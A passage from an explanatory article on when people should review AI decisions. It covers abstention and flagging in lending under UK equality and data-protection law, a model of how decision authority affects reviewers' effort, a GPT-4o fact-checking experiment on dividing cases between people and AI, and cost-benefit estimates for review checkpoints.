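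The paper also distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to missing knowledge. A phone call to the electrician can reveal why her income fell, but not whether someone will steal her van next year. Reviewers can reduce only the uncertainty due to missing knowledge, so a lender gains most by sending them cases where the model had thin or contradictory data. Neither method helps when the model is wrong but its confidence score is high, which can happen if the software reads £24,000 as £240,000.

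The discrimination problem arises because models tend to be less certain about groups that appear less often in their training data. Suppose the model abstains above the same uncertainty threshold for everyone, and 5% of applicants from a large group and 20% from a small one exceed it. Applicants from the small group are then four times as likely to wait for an officer who decides without the model's help, and their outcome depends more on which officer they get.

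Sargeant and colleagues think this is unlikely to be direct discrimination under Britain's Equality Act 2010, because uncertainty depends on data quality and other factors rather than on group membership itself. It could well be indirect discrimination, which occurs when a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The lender would then have to show that the rule was a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as fewer wrongful refusals. That would be difficult because the lender has less discriminatory options, such as recalibrating the model, setting different thresholds for different groups, or using flags.

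The paper concludes that flagging is legally preferable. All applicants go through the same process, and the officer keeps a prediction that may still be informative. The paper's main concern about flags is that an officer may see a flagged recommendation to approve and refuse anyway, possibly out of prejudice. Flagging would hurt the protected groups it was meant to help if their applications were refused this way more often than others.

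The paper cites a study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang to show that overrides rarely correct a model's bias. It describes the study as evidence about lenders, but the study examined American judges deciding on bail, so it is weaker evidence about loan officers. Sargeant and colleagues call for research on whether flags lead to different override rates for different groups.

The paper also identifies a conflict between two British laws. Data protection law gives a lender a reason to involve a person, because the safeguards for automated decisions then no longer apply. But under equality law, the lender may be liable if that person's overrides disadvantage a protected group. The paper recommends recording how uncertain the model was, whether the system intervened, and why the officer agreed or disagreed. A lender could use those records to check whether flagged applicants from one group are refused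 more often than similar flagged applicants from another.

### How authority affects effort

The rule treats the catch rate as fixed, but people may work less carefully when software decides more, a danger that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) compares to falling asleep at the wheel. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans model an employer that can give the final decision to a person or an AI. The AI's choices fit the employer's aims better, but the employer may also want the person to investigate, and people make less effort if their findings are unlikely to affect the decision.

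For example, suppose investigating an application takes a loan officer effort worth $10, and the officer gains $50 if the findings settle the case. If the AI leaves 30% of cases to the officer, the officer gains an average of $15 per investigation, which is worth the effort. If a better AI leaves only 10%, the average gain falls to $5 and the officer stops investigating.

In the model, an employer that wants the person's effort is therefore more likely to give that person authority, to invest less in making the AI reliable, and to adopt an AI that may be biased. These results describe incentives and include no data on the size of the effects. A lender that deliberately kept a worse AI would also expose every applicant to that AI's mistakes. The lender would usually do better to pay officers for accurate decisions, or to tell them only about the cases that depend on their judgment.

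### An experiment on dividing the work

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) offers a way to decide which cases people should handle without modelling their psychology. For each probability *x* the AI might report, the researchers measure *V*(*x*), the share of cases people classify correctly after seeing *x*. If the AI's probabilities are accurate, following the AI is right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger. A case should go to a person only if *V*(*x*) is higher than that.

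They tested this on fact-checking. In July 2024, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true or false, after seeing an estimate from GPT-4o, then a leading model, of the chance that each was true. Participants could search the internet, which the AI could not, and earned 35 cents for every correct answer. When the AI's estimate was 50%, they were right 62% of the time. When it was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%.

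In September 2024 the researchers tried five arrangements on about 2,000 other people. The table adds the AI's own accuracy.

| Arrangement | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three broad estimates | 72.5% |
| The AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| The AI decides when confident, and people decide the rest without seeing its estimate | 74.7% |
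| The AI decides when confident, and people see its estimate for the rest | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between the AI and people worked better than having people review them all. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing people its estimates for the rest made no significant difference. Predictions from the first stage were within 1.6 percentage points of the actual accuracy of all five arrangements, so a firm might be able to use the method to compare designs before trying them.

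Overconfidence explains most of the mistakes people made in using the AI. Of the statements that first-stage participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Correcting people's excessive trust in their own information would raise accuracy by an estimated 1.7 points, compared with an estimated 0.1 for correcting their neglect of the AI.

Professionals may err differently. An earlier study, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), found that radiologists gave the AI too little weight and ignored the overlap between its information and their own. The study recommended giving most cases either to a person or to the AI, and rarely to both. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study the second error mathematically in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*. A loan officer makes this error by counting the bakery's fire again when the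 model's estimate already reflects the fire.

In a 2026 revision of their paper, Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with internet access that was right 86.4% of the time. The best arrangement would send people 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would be only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than the AI alone, down from 2.3. If people saw every AI estimate and made every decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. These figures assume that people respond to the new model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's, which nobody has tested.

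The calculation leaves out the cost of people's time. A gain of 0.4 points from 13.9% of the cases means people prevent about three errors per 100 cases they handle. At $20 a case, human review pays for itself only if an error costs about $700 or more. With GPT-4o, the break-even cost was about $400 per error.

The results may not carry over to lending because the participants, unlike loan officers, were amateurs, learned the right answer after every statement, and made errors that all counted equally. Other evidence on dividing tasks is scarce. Only three of the more than 100 experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues tested it, according to Big Medium's *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*.

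### Whether a checkpoint earns its cost

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) uses "checkpoint" to mean a place where software pauses until a person gives permission or other input. A firm can apply the review rule to a whole checkpoint by adding up a month's cases. Suppose reviewers check 2,000 payments, 2% of the payments are wrong, and each error the reviewers catch saves $3,000.

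| | Number | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 24 | +$72,000 |
| Correct payments spoiled | about 20 | −$9,800 |
| Reviews | 2,000 | −$40,000 |
| Net gain | | $22,200 |

The firm's records will probably show about 44 overrides without distinguishing good ones from bad. A manager who counts them all as errors caught will value them at $132,000 and greatly overstate the checkpoint's benefit. To avoid this, the firm needs to plant errors and re-examine overrides, as described earlier.

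A more direct test is to let a random half of the eligible cases skip the checkpoint for a while. If 1,000 payments skip it and 1,000 go through it, the firm should later find about 20 of the software's errors in the first group and eight in the second. Because the test lets errors through, the firm should limit it to payments it can recover. For loans, it can follow Agarwal and colleagues and compare people's decisions with the model's at each level of estimated risk. Loan officers may, for example, add value when the estimated risk is between 6% and 10% and lose money at all other levels.

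To assess a checkpoint that exists to prevent a rare disaster, a firm has to rely on drills and on reconstructions of past accidents elsewhere, because no trial of this kind can do it. If a $50 million error happens once in 20 years and the checkpoint would catch it 60% of the time, the checkpoint saves an average of $1.5 million a year, although in 19 years out of 20 there will be no such error to catch. The firm should also allow for deterrence, because staff who know that someone will look at a payment may prepare it more carefully or decide not to steal.

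### What the rule leaves out

The rule doesn't specify whose losses to include in *H*. A bank that counts only its own losses will skip some reviews that do more good than harm, as with phone calls to refused applicants.

Some people are entitled to a review even if it prevents little loss. If wrongly refusing a $300 loan causes a $300 loss, reviewing a refusal prevents $3.60 of loss on average, but in Britain, and usually in the EU, the applicant can still ask for a person to intervene. The moral claim to a hearing doesn't depend on the amount either. Customers also have a right to approve large commitments of their own money, however rarely the software is wrong. Equality law also limits how decisions are chosen for review, because the criterion that saves the most money overall may unlawfully disadvantage a protected group.

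A bank should first set aside time for the people it owes a review, then use the rule to allocate whatever time is left. If its staff can review 45 cases a day and ten applicants have asked for a human review, the bank uses the rule to choose the other 35 cases. It could instead include these rights in the rule by adding the expected fine to *H*, but they would then have little effect on which cases it reviewed wherever enforcement was weak. If regulators discover one breach in 1,000, a $100,000 fine adds only $100 to *H*.
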